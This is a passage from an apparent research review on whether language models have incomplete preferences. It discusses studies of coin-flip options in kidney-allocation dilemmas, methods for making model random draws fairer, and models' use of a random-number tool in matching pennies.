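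A single ranking can still break the rule without any cycle if some outcomes have noisier utilities than others, as the model fitted in *Utility Engineering* allows. Suppose x and y have fixed utilities of 2 and 1, and z has an average utility of 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Then x beats y every time and y beats z 69% of the time. The rule requires x to beat z every time, but it does so only 84% of the time. Violations of the rule are therefore evidence against a ranking with equal noise, but only actual cycles, like the one with the athlete, are also evidence against the kind of ranking used in *Utility Engineering*.

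To explain the pattern, Chawla and colleagues fitted a model with up to five rankings. For each answer, the fitted model draws one ranking, with fixed odds, and chooses between the two items according to it. On pairs not used in the fitting, it usually predicted choices at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and the half-lives. On the car dilemmas, Google's Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking, while DeepSeek-R1 14B spread its answers over nearly five. Human respondents also needed more than one. A ranking that protected children and pregnant women accounted for 59% of their choices, and one that protected doctors, executives and people who obeyed the traffic signal accounted for 26%.

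A model that gives several different rankings in a factual task may be making several mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. An analyst counting its answers about Denver would find them divided, but the model wasn't indifferent about Denver's size or choosing to leave the question to chance.

The same mechanism would mislead an analyst in a test about jobs. Suppose a model ranks a law firm job well above an orchestra job in 60% of conversations and well below it in the other 40%. In 20 fresh conversations, it would choose the firm about 12 times, which looks like indecision. Adding $500 to the firm's salary would change neither ranking, so the split would stay at 60–40. A divided choice that a small improvement fails to settle is the classic sign of incomparability, but here the model had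 a complete preference in each conversation.

Whether the model as a whole has incomplete preferences depends on what we count as the agent. A model with two opposed rankings resembles the person in Aumann's theory whose utility functions disagree, except that it draws one ranking and follows it instead of remaining undecided. If we treat each conversation as a separate agent, each agent's preferences are complete. The experiment asked each question in a separate conversation, so it can't show how stable the rankings are within one. An experimenter could test this by asking related questions in the same conversation and checking whether the answers are consistent, as they would be if the model kept to one ranking.

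The rankings themselves also call for caution. Chawla and colleagues present them as a description of behaviour and don't claim that a model contains them. They have no independent evidence for the rankings, such as an analysis of the models' written reasoning, and they note that errors correlated across comparisons could look like several rankings. To handle undecided answers, their statistical model assumes that with some probability the language model flips a fair coin. This works for a habit of choosing the first option or a certain letter, because such habits average out to one half over all the orders and labels. But if a language model settles undecided comparisons by returning a favourite item, those choices would enter the fitted rankings as preferences and might even produce an extra ranking.

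### Why the coin option escapes most of this

These errors don't invalidate a test in which the prompt offers "flip a coin" as a third answer, because the experimenter tosses the coin. A model that says heads 85% of the time when asked to simulate a flip can choose that answer as well as a model that simulates flips fairly.

But the habit of returning one favourite answer also affects how a model chooses among three options, such as two jobs and a coin flip. Suppose the logit for "flip a coin" leads the next-best answer by 5 on one pair of jobs and by 10 on another, and trails the best answer by 5 on a third. At temperature 1, the model picks the coin in about 99% of calls on the first pair, nearly all calls on the second and fewer than 1% on the third. The counts show which answer leads but almost nothing about the size of the lead, and if the lead is small, a slight change in wording could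 turn 99% into 1%.

Human data have less of this problem, because the share who choose the coin usually combines many people. When more of Agranov and Ortoleva's subjects paid for a coin on hard questions than on easy ones, the difference reflected how many people found each kind worth randomizing over. A hundred calls to one model are closer to a hundred answers from one person who can't remember the earlier ones. If all hundred choose the coin, the model is not necessarily more undecided than one that chooses it in 60 calls. Counting the pairs of jobs on which a model prefers the coin gives more information than counting its answers on a single pair, but that count would also be high for a model that tends to answer "flip a coin" whatever the options are.

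## What do models do when they are offered a coin flip, and why?

How often models choose a coin flip depends heavily on the question. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) had models decide which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and the models almost never chose to flip a coin. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, three of the same researchers (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) put a similar question to mostly newer models, which left the decision to chance in 83% of their answers. People chose chance in about 30% of their answers to each kind of question.

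### Age, drinking and dependent children

Dickerson and colleagues took 14 questions from a survey of people described in *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020). Each question gives two patients' ages, how many alcoholic drinks they had per day before their diagnosis, and how many children depend on them. In nine questions the patients differ in only one respect. For example, one is 18 and the other 32, and neither drank or has children. In the other five they differ in several. For example, one is 55, has two children and had two drinks a day, and the other is 18, has no children and didn't drink.

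The options were "Choose Patient A", "Flip a coin" and "Choose Patient B". The nine models, all from 2024 and 2025, included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each answered the 14 questions 60 times at temperature 1 and could see its earlier answers within each run.

The models very rarely chose the coin. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the others, but far less often than people did. In the original survey, 62 people each answered 15 questions of this kind with a coin option, and they chose the coin in 275 of their 930 answers.

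The models might have avoided the coin flip because "flip a coin" can sound callous when a person's life is at stake. Dickerson and colleagues therefore tried four other third answers: "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The wording had some effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but models still rarely chose the third answer.

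Asking each question in a fresh conversation changed the results slightly. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the coin every time on two questions, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 each did so on one. In these questions, the patients differed only in how much they drank. At temperature 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always chose the coin, but those rates mean little because the models also produced so much gibberish that the researchers had to keep asking until they got a clear answer.

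Dickerson and colleagues then trained four open models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, on human answers. These came from a larger survey by McElfresh and colleagues, in which 132 people each answered 40 randomly generated questions with a coin option. The models trained on each person's first 30 answers (3,960 in all) and then predicted the last ten. Before training, none of the four ever chose the coin. Afterwards they chose it often, and the best of them, Qwen 3 14B, predicted 66% of answers correctly, up from 45%. A simple decision tree fitted to the same data did about as well, at 64%.

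But the trained models often chose the coin on the wrong questions. More than 60% of their coin answers were on questions where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin. If people chose the coin on about 30% of these questions too, a program that chose it at random would be wrong in about 70% of its coin answers, so the trained models did only slightly better at best. Some of the error was unavoidable, because the models did not know whose answer they were predicting and people differ a great deal in how they use the coin. In this survey, 26 of the 132 people never chose it.

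### What people mean by choosing the coin

People who choose the coin often lean towards one patient, although Dickerson and colleagues treat it as a way to express indecision. McElfresh and colleagues gave the 15 questions, without a coin option, to a second group of 60 people. This group chose the more popular patient in 751 of 900 answers, or 83%. If people chose the coin only when they found the patients equal, dividing the first group's coin answers evenly between the two patients would give roughly the same share. Instead it gives 77%, a statistically significant difference.

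We can use the same figures to estimate how the people who chose the coin would have decided without it. In the group with a coin option, 62% of answers were for the more popular patient and 30% were for the coin. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 70% of the coin answers would have gone to the more popular patient had there been no coin. People with such a leaning might still want the coin because the difference between the patients seems too small to justify letting one die. In one of the paper's examples, two patients differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other four. People who had to pick overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most preferred the coin when they could have it.

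McElfresh and colleagues also tested several possible reasons for choosing the coin. They wrote a formula for each and fitted it to the individual answers of the 106 people in the larger survey who had chosen the coin at least once. In the first four formulas, a person flips when the patients seem too similar, when both seem deserving, when neither seems deserving, or when neither patient is better on every attribute. For completeness, they added a fifth in which a person flips when the patients are very different.

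For 29 people, the best-fitting rule was to flip the coin when the patients are similar. For 22 it was to flip when both patients are deserving, for 11 when they are very different, and for 8 when both are undeserving. Flipping when the patients' attributes conflict, the rule closest to incomparability, was the best fit for nobody. For the other 36 people, the best fit was a general-purpose model that includes no reason for flipping. These counts are rough, because each fit used only 20 answers, and a rule as strange as flipping when the patients are very different should not have been the best fit for 11 people. But the counts don't support the idea that people mostly choose the coin because they can't compare the patients.

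McElfresh and colleagues mention that some people may also flip a coin because it seems fair, or to avoid a difficult decision or personal responsibility for it.

### A smoker and a non-smoker

Hosseini and colleagues adapted their question from a study of people by Lok Chan and others. Patients A and B are identical in all relevant respects, except that Patient B smoked, drank heavily or abused drugs, which can lead to kidney failure, and stopped after the diagnosis. The doctor thinks a relapse is unlikely and expects both patients to recover equally well and live equally long. The possible answers are Patient A, Patient B and "decide randomly". Depending on the version, Patient B knew the risk, did not know it but could easily have found out, or had no easy way of knowing.

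The 12 models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Seven ran both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. Each configuration answered every version ten times at temperature 1.

In the earlier study, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to Patient A, 3.2% gave it to Patient B, and the remaining 29% chose to decide randomly. The models decided randomly in 82.6% of their answers. Configurations with reasoning chose Patient A 9.4% of the time, compared with 24.7% for those without it. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5.4 mini were clear exceptions. Llama 4 Scout nearly always chose Patient A and never decided randomly. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human pattern, but it gave the kidney to Patient B in about 20% of its answers, whereas few people chose Patient B.

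Reasoning made the models slightly more likely to choose chance. The seven models that could run both ways chose it 88.0% of the time with reasoning and 81.5% without it. Because more thought strengthened the choice, Hosseini and colleagues take it as a sign of a stable commitment. But most of the change came from two models. With reasoning, the rate at which DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the kidney to Patient A fell from 32.8% to 1.7%, and GPT-5.4 mini's rate fell from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five models gave it to Patient A at most 5% of the time in either mode, so reasoning could not have lowered their rates much.

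The 83% figure also depends on how the researchers asked. In the main experiment, each model answered all versions of the scenario in one conversation, and every prompt also asked whether it would be unfair to decide based on Patient B's behaviour. When the researchers asked only the allocation question, in a fresh conversation, the share choosing chance fell to 64%. In the main experiment, the models may have repeated their earlier answers, and the fairness question may have given them the idea of a lottery. Still, 64% is more than twice the human rate, and nothing in the shorter prompt suggested fairness.

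### Fairness as a reason to randomize

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of Dickerson and colleagues to how the patients differ. In the earlier questions, patients differed in age and dependent children, which many people regard as legitimate reasons to favour one of them, so the models had grounds for a decision. In the later question, the patients differ only in Patient B's past behaviour, which the models don't count. On this account, choosing the lottery is a way of treating the two patients equally, not a sign that the model can't rank them.

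Fairness can make a lottery attractive even to someone with complete preferences. Suppose an agent values giving the kidney to either patient at 10 points, and adds 2 points if both patients had an equal chance of getting it. The lottery is then worth 12 points, so the agent strictly prefers it to choosing a patient directly and would give up something to get it, even though it ranks the two patients equally.

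Now suppose Patient A would live longer, so that giving A the kidney is worth 10 + d points. The lottery is worth the average of the two outcomes plus 2, which is 12 + d/2, so the agent keeps choosing it until d exceeds 4. If d is 3, for example, the agent prefers that A get the kidney rather than B, but it still asks for the lottery because the lottery is worth 13.5 points and choosing A is worth 13. In a sweetening test, this agent, like a hedger, would look as if it couldn't compare the patients.

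Fairness can be a motive only when at least two parties have a claim to something. The woman choosing between a law firm and an orchestra is deciding about her own career, so she has little reason to give each employer an equal chance. Questions about who should get a scarce resource are therefore a poor way to test for incomparability, and questions about options that affect only the chooser are better.

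Several results support the fairness explanation. When Hosseini and colleagues asked whether it would be unfair to decide based on Patient B's behaviour, the models averaged 5.6 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), while people averaged 3.9. An agent that just found the patients hard to compare would have no particular reason to call such a decision unfair.

The researchers also asked about a hip replacement. Smoking makes poor wound healing and infection more likely after this surgery, which is a medical reason to favour the non-smoker, but it does not cause the illness. Without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose the lottery when smokers needed a kidney or a lung cancer treatment, but chose the non-smoker in 85% of its answers about hips. DeepSeek-V4-Pro without reasoning chose the non-smoker more often for hips too, in 73% of its answers compared with 33%.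 These two models apparently chose the lottery only when they had no acceptable reason to pick one patient. Most of the other models preferred the lottery for hips too, and the difference between hips and the other scenarios was not statistically significant across all models.

Dickerson's results fit this explanation less well. In three of the 14 questions, the patients differ only in how much they drank before the diagnosis, which is also past behaviour that may have harmed their health. When the models had to choose, they mostly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, and when they could flip a coin, they rarely did. The explanation still holds if drinking counted as medical information. The earlier prompts do not give the patients the same prospects, so a model could reasonably expect the heavier drinker to do worse after the transplant. In fresh conversations, the questions on which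 three models switched to the coin were the ones about drinking, which also supports the explanation.

The models chose Patient A in 24.2% of answers when Patient B had known the risk, and in 7.5% when Patient B had no easy way of knowing. So some models seem to weigh blame for past behaviour, though much less than people do.

The models blamed Patient B less than people did, which may explain part of the gap in how often they chose the lottery, but not all of it. In the scenarios with a lottery, the models rated Patient B's responsibility for the kidney failure at 3.9 out of 7 on average, and people rated it at 5.2. When Patient B had known the risk, the models' rating rose to 5.1, close to the human average, but they still chose Patient A only about a quarter of the time.

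Finally, the two studies share only one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and Hosseini and colleagues did not run their newer models on the older questions. Some of the difference between the studies' results may therefore come from changes in how companies train models rather than from what the patients have in common.

### Caution and trained habits

A model might choose the lottery to avoid giving a controversial answer about who should live. The best test of this is to offer an answer that avoids the decision without giving the patients equal chances. Hosseini and colleagues reran the kidney question with four wordings of the third answer on five models, testing four of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of nine configurations.

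Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the third answer every time, regardless of its content. They account for four of the nine configurations, so we can calculate how often the other five, which belong to GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama 3.3, chose it.

| Third answer | All nine configurations | Remaining five (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| "Decide randomly" | 79.3% | 63% |
| "Leave it to chance" | 77.8% | 60% |
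| "Flip a coin" | 73.5% | 52% |
| "Decline to choose" | 59.1% | 26% |

The word "coin" can't explain why the two studies disagree, since models chose "flip a coin" nearly as often as "decide randomly". Hosseini and colleagues conclude from the last row that the models' choices depend on whether both patients get an equal chance. That describes the remaining five configurations well, since they chose "decline to choose", which avoids the question without a lottery, less than half as often as "decide randomly".

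The test can't separate fairness from caution in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Both chose the third answer under every wording, as would a model that merely avoids picking a patient. But a model that treats favouring either patient as wrong might also decline when it isn't offered a lottery. Claude Haiku's answers about hip replacements are evidence against general caution, because it chose a patient there.

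The models usually give fairness as their reason for choosing the lottery, but their explanations are weaker evidence than they seem. Hosseini and colleagues collected 450 answers with reasoning from five models, and 83% of these chose the lottery. In 279 cases, the model chose the lottery even though it had rated Patient B as highly responsible. In 97% of those, the reasoning mentioned this responsibility but set it aside for the sake of fairness or equal treatment. However, a keyword program did most of the labelling, and almost any defence of a lottery will mention equal chances. The two OpenAI models' reasons were explanations requested in the prompt, because OpenAI does not release their private reasoning. A model's explanation of its own choice can also be wrong, as with GPT-5.5's supposedly random picks of weekend activities.

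The researchers add that stronger models choose the lottery more often, 98% of the time for two leading models and an average of 72% for three smaller ones. Most of that gap comes from GPT-5.4 mini, which chose the lottery 41% of the time, while the other two smaller models chose it 89% and 87% of the time.

Training could have produced both the lottery answers and the reasons for them. Hosseini and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback penalizes answers that could look discriminatory, which plausibly strengthens a preference for equal chances. They doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the models call the alternative to a lottery unfair and choose the lottery more often when they reason. But training that discourages discriminatory answers would probably also teach a model to call discrimination unfair, and to say so when it reasons, so neither observation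 rules out a trained habit.

Fine-tuning on fewer than 4,000 examples of human answers was also enough to make models that had never chosen the coin choose it often. This did not require them to become worse at comparing patients. If two models choose the coin at different rates, the difference may therefore come only from their training, not from one model having more incomparable options.

A trained habit and a commitment to fairness may also be two descriptions of the same thing. A person who learned as a child to share equally has both. The distinction matters less to an experimenter looking for incomplete preferences, because in either case the model may choose the lottery even if it can rank the patients.

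### Reasoning about other people's preferences

An experimenter can also let a model leave a comparison open by offering an answer such as "there is not enough information to decide". In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested whether models can identify when a question about someone's preferences has no answer. They gave four models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b) descriptions of various people's preferences and asked questions such as whether a person prefers one item to another. Some of the questions could not be answered from the description, for example because the person's list left out an item.

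When the prompt did not mention that a question might have no answer, the models did much worse on the unanswerable questions than on the others, and in several settings almost never recognized them. Often they made an assumption and answered anyway. In some questions, they had to compare two bundles of items when neither bundle was better item by item. The models nearly always ranked the bundle with the best single item higher, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle contained 20.

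The models also sometimes declared two items incomparable when they were not. Some descriptions listed only certain comparisons, such as a over b and b over c, and the model had to work out whether these connected two items. GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b often stopped searching too early and missed a chain of comparisons that did. Claude and Gemini more often gave a definite answer, or rejected the input as faulty, when no chain existed.

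When multiple-choice questions included the option "there is not enough information to decide", the models recognized more of the unanswerable questions. But in the questions about chains of comparisons, Claude also chose this option when the preferences determined the answer. Offering an undecided answer can make a model choose it more often, whether or not it is correct.

These results measure how well models reason about preferences described in a prompt. Each question has a correct answer that follows from the description, so a wrong answer is a logical mistake about somebody else's preferences. When a model chooses between a law firm and an orchestra for itself, it has no such description to reason from. A model could be poor at spotting gaps in other people's preferences and still have gaps in its own, or reason perfectly about others while having a complete ranking itself. For coin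 options, the study is mainly a warning that a model may give or withhold the answers "I can't compare these" and "I don't know" because of how the question is set up.

### How much a request for the coin reveals

Fairness, caution and trained habits can make a model ask for a coin flip even when it can rank the two options or finds them exactly equal. How much this weakens the evidence depends on how often it happens. The calculation below is only illustrative, because nobody has measured any of its three inputs.

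Suppose a model can't compare the options in 20 out of 100 pairs, and it asks for the coin on 80% of those pairs and 30% of the rest. It then asks for the coin on 16 incomparable pairs and 24 comparable ones, so only 40% of its requests come from incomparable pairs. An experimenter who took every request as a sign of incomparability would be wrong more often than right, even though the model asks for the coin far more often when it can't compare the options.

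The table shows how the result changes if the model asks for the coin more or less often on the other 80 pairs.

| Coin rate on the other pairs | Requests on incomparable pairs | Requests on other pairs | Chance that a request means incomparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| 30% | 16 | 24 | 40% |
| 80% | 16 | 64 | 20% |

In the middle row, a pair is more informative when the model does not ask for the coin. Only 4 of the 60 such pairs are incomparable, so the chance of incomparability falls from 20% to about 7%. In the last row, the model asks for the coin equally often on both kinds of pair, so a request leaves the chance at 20%.

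## Can prompting or an outside random number generator repair the draw?

When a model asks for a coin flip, someone else can flip the coin. But in a repeated-choice test, or after an instruction such as "if you cannot decide, pick at random", the model has to make the draw itself, and its bias toward certain answers distorts the result. Some researchers have tried to correct this by giving the model a procedure for making better draws in its own text, and others by giving it a random number from outside.

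### Computing the choice from a random-looking string

The procedure that Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o failed because it began with a random number, which the model could not produce. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) instead prompt the model to write an arbitrary-looking string of characters, use the whole string to work out its choice, and then answer.

Suppose a model must choose between the law firm and the orchestra with even odds, and it writes the string "k7Qz". Computers store these four characters as the numbers 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365. If an odd total stands for the orchestra, the model answers "the orchestra". To give the firm a 70% chance, the model could instead use the last digit of the total, with 0 to 6 standing for the firm and 7 to 9 for the orchestra. Here the last digit is 5, so it would answer "the firm".

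A long string helps because adding up its character codes reduces their bias. Suppose each character has an odd code 80% of the time, whatever the other characters are. A one-character string would give the orchestra 80% of the time. The total of two characters is odd 32% of the time, the total of four 44%, and the total of eight 49%. If each character's chance of being odd differs from 50% by d, the chance for a total of n characters differs from 50% by (2d)^n / 2. With d = 0.3 and 24 characters, the difference is less than three in a million. Misaki and Akiba prove a similar bound for any number of options.

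That proof assumes that the characters are independent, which is unlikely for text from a language model. They also prove a bound that allows for dependence, but only for a function picked at random from a particular family. In the reasoning they examined, DeepSeek-R1 instead mostly used a plain sum, as above, or a rolling hash, which multiplies each character's code by a number that depends on its position before adding. So the experiments are better evidence than the proofs.

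Misaki and Akiba tested five models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the total variation distance from the target, averaged over ten rounds of 100 draws, for a coin that should land tails 70% of the time and for a choice among nine options, one with a probability of 36% and the others with 8% each.

| Model | 70–30 coin, plain request | 70–30 coin, with string | Nine options, plain request | Nine options, with string |
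|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.300 | 0.108 | 0.633 | 0.222 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.297 | 0.062 | 0.638 | 0.245 |
| o4-mini | 0.280 | 0.131 | 0.230 | 0.148 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.296 | 0.045 | 0.609 | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.262 | 0.043 | 0.458 | 0.137 |
| Ordinary random number generator | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.128 | 0.128 |

With the string, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 came about as close to both targets as a random number generator does in 100 draws. The other three models improved but were still clearly off.

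QwQ-32B did slightly worse with the string on a fair coin, and its distance rose from 0.050 to 0.066. To find out why, Misaki and Akiba examined 1,000 of its replies. In 947 of them, the string began with the digit 7. This does no harm if the model uses the whole string, but in 50 replies it used only the first character. That character was a 7 in 45 of those replies, and 43 of the 45 answers were tails.

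Longer strings do not always help either. DeepSeek-R1's distance from the nine-option target was 0.446 with strings of 8 characters and 0.141 with about 24, but it rose to 0.264 when the prompt asked for 128. Misaki and Akiba attribute the rise to mistakes in the longer arithmetic. The method is also less reliable with small models. Generating a string made Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B worse at flipping a fair coin, though it helped both with the 70–30 coin.

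They also warn that a reasoning model may make up a calculation without using the string unless the prompt tells it to write the calculation out. This matters for preference tests because the model chooses which remainder stands for which option, and can do so after seeing the string. A model that leaned towards the firm could find that the total was odd and then assign odd totals to the firm. The options in these tests were coin faces, hand signs and ordinary English words, so the results don't show whether a model does this when it prefers one option.

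### Letting the model accept or reject a proposed answer

Rejection sampling is an old statistical method for turning draws from one distribution into draws from another. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) adapts it into a natural-language prompt for language models, called verbalized rejection sampling. The prompt states the target odds, the odds of the process that proposes candidates, and one candidate. The model only accepts or rejects that candidate instead of picking an answer itself. After a rejection, the experimenter can supply a new candidate.

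Suppose the target is 70% for the firm and 30% for the orchestra, and a fair coin proposes the candidates. The coin proposes the firm too rarely, so the method scales the acceptance probabilities to make the firm's 100%. The model should then accept the orchestra with probability 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. Out of 100 proposals, it would accept the firm about 50 times and the orchestra about 21 times, so the firm would make up 50 of the 71 accepted proposals, or about 70%.

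The model must still randomly accept the orchestra 43% of the time, but an error in that rate changes the result less than an error in a direct draw would. If the model accepts the orchestra 60% of the time, the orchestra's final share is 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%, instead of 30%. A 17-point error in the acceptance rate becomes a 7.5-point error in the result. The method would fail if the model treated 43% as "less likely than not" and rejected every orchestra, because the firm's share would then be 100%.

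Xiao and colleagues tested 101 targets for a coin, from 0% to 100% in one-point steps, with 100 calls for each target. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B missed the target by an average of about 20 points when it drew directly and about 6 when it used rejection sampling, in which it accepted or rejected candidates. Perfect draws would miss by about 3 points with 100 calls. Rejection sampling also made the wording of the prompt matter less. In direct draws, stating only the probability of a 1 gave twice the error of stating both probabilities, but with rejection sampling all four wordings they tried gave errors between 5 and 8 points. Xiao and colleagues report that rejection sampling also improved the other three models they tested, and that longer reasoning before a direct draw was not a reliable substitute.

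For a preference test, the most important case is a 50–50 target with candidates proposed by a fair coin. The model should then accept every candidate, so all the randomness comes from the experimenter's coin. But the model can still skew the result by rejecting candidates unevenly. If it rejects 30% of the orchestra proposals and none of the firm proposals, the firm makes up 0.5/0.85, or 59%, of the accepted draws.

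### Models that write their own random-number code

Many chat models can write and run short programs, but this doesn't guarantee a fair draw. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code when asked for a digit from 0 to 9. The models always called Python's standard function for random integers, but the digits were still skewed.

Gu and colleagues suspect that a fixed seed is the cause, though they inferred this from their results. The seed is the number from which a software generator starts its sequence, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Python's generator with the seed 42, for example, always returns 0.6394 first. If a service opens a fresh Python session for each conversation and always sets this seed, a model that takes the firm for any number below 0.7 will take the firm in 20 conversations out of 20, even though its code and its rule are correct.

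Their remedy supports the suspicion. When they told the models to seed the generator, for example with the current time, Gemini 3 Pro did so and its digits had the right distribution. Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left out the seeding line, and their digits stayed skewed to varying degrees. Calls made at almost the same moment could also produce certain numbers too often, presumably because they shared a time and therefore a seed.

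A model can also do the generator's arithmetic in its own text, without running code. When Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a generator's code and a seed, its result matched the real output in 97.5% of cases, compared with 21.3% for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. But this method needs a new seed for every call, and when the models chose their own seeds they favoured certain numbers, so the bias moved from the answer to the seed. Gu and colleagues suggest giving models a generator that runs outside the conversation and keeps its place in the sequence between calls.

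### Stated odds, with and without a tool

Foster tested such an outside randomizer with six recent models. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash are commercial, while Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning have public weights. In one task, the model had to choose a named letter with a given probability and the other letter otherwise. Foster used nine probabilities from 1% to 99% and three pairs of letters, with both assignments of the letters to the probabilities and both listing orders. Every choice took place in a new conversation.

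Without a tool, the models almost always chose the likelier letter. When the odds were uneven and the models reasoned before answering, Claude Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen chose the likelier letter in every reply. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840. A keyword search of Gemma's reasoning found the outcome of an imagined draw, such as a die landing on a number, in 64.5% of its replies. Since Gemma never chose the less likely letter, either the imagined draws always favoured the likelier one or Gemma ignored their outcomes.

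Reasoning made Nemotron and Qwen less random. When Nemotron answered immediately, it gave the less likely letter 1,450 times, but mostly because it favoured whichever letter the prompt named, even when that letter had a 1% chance. Qwen's average error rose from 9.1 to 18.4 points when it reasoned first.

At even odds, the order of the letters could matter a great deal. Gemini chose the named letter in 51% of its replies overall, close to the 50% expected from a fair coin, but in 35% when the prompt listed that letter first and 67% when it listed it second.

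Foster also ran a version in which the model made ten choices in a row and could see its earlier ones. At even odds, this brought five of the six models to between 49% and 55%, but they did it by switching letters on 80% to 99% of consecutive choices. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, which a fair coin would produce only about a quarter of the time. At odds of one in three, Gemma chose the named letter exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 sequences. At uneven odds, the three commercial models still chose the likelier letter almost every time.

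In the last version, the models could call a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The prompt described the tool as available "if you find it useful" and did not explain how to turn the number into a letter. The table shows the average error across the nine probabilities, in percentage points, for replies with reasoning. Its last column gives the error we would expect from perfect draws with the same number of replies.

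| Model | No tool | Tool available | Perfect draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

A model that always gave the likelier letter would have an error of 15.4 points even if it handled the fair coin perfectly, so the errors without a tool are about what we would expect from models that don't randomize at all when the odds are uneven. With the tool, every model was about as accurate as perfect draws. The commercial models called the tool for every decision, and the others for more than 99%.

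When Misaki and Akiba gave DeepSeek-R1 random-number tools for open-ended writing tasks, it often got the tools' names or arguments wrong. Foster's results suggest that newer models don't have this problem, at least with a tool that takes no arguments.

### A game in which nobody tells the model to randomize

The tool works when a prompt states the odds. In a preference test, nobody tells the model what odds to use, or whether to use chance at all. Foster's other task, a version of the game matching pennies, is closer to this situation. Two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time. Row wins more if their choices match, and Column wins more if they differ. In the basic version with prizes in hundreds of dollars, the payoffs are as follows, with Row's prize first.

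| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $200, $100 | $100, $200 |
| Row plays Bottom | $100, $200 | $200, $100 |

Either player can exploit a predictable opponent, so in equilibrium both randomize. If Row plays Top with probability r, Column expects 100r + 200(1 − r) dollars from Left and 200r + 100(1 − r) from Right. These are equal only at r = 1/2, so Row should play Top half the time. Foster then raised Row's prize for Top and Left from $200 to $400 or $800. Row's prizes don't appear in this calculation, so Row should still play Top half the time. Column should play Left less often, because Top is now more attractive to Row. With a prize of $800, Row's two options have equal expected value only if Column plays Left one time in eight.

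The prompt listed the payoffs, labeled the options with neutral letters instead of names such as Top and Left, and asked for one choice. It didn't tell the model to randomize, and no money was paid.

Without the tool, the models nearly always picked one answer. In the basic version, Row's two options are equivalent, and the models almost always chose whichever one the prompt listed first. As Row, Gemma did so in all 1,440 replies, and the three commercial models each did so in 348 to 355 of 360. Because the order of the options was counterbalanced, every model's pooled share of Top was close to 50%, as equilibrium requires, even though the models were hardly randomizing.

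With the $800 prize, Row chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, depending on the model. This departs from equilibrium, but 96% of people also chose Top in the experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt from which Foster took the game.

Nemotron's habit of choosing the first-listed option persisted even when the two options no longer looked alike. As Column, it chose that option in 95.5% of its replies, and its pooled share of Left stayed near 47% in both versions with a raised prize. In answers without reasoning, it also chose an option 48 percentage points more often when the option's letter was Z than when it was W.

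The models often identified randomizing as the right strategy. Foster read a sample of replies to the versions with a raised prize, and every sampled reply from Gemma and Qwen worked out the equilibrium odds and then argued for a single action. In one, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then added "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top.

### Which models reach for the tool, and when

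The table below shows the share of game decisions in which each model requested a number when the tool was available. The last two columns show the average distance from the equilibrium odds in percentage points. Perfect play would produce a distance of about 2 points for the three commercial models and 1 for the others.

| Model | Basic version | Prize doubled | Prize quadrupled | Error, no tool | Error, tool available |
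|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.9% | 99.6% | 98.6% | 17.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.2% | 86.1% | 84.9% | 19.5 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 86.7% | 37.6% | 17.1 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2% | 11.4% | 2.2% | 18.5 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 96.2% | 68.3% | 56.4% | 22.2 | 8.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97.3% | 94.9% | 93.0% | 25.2 | 5.4 |

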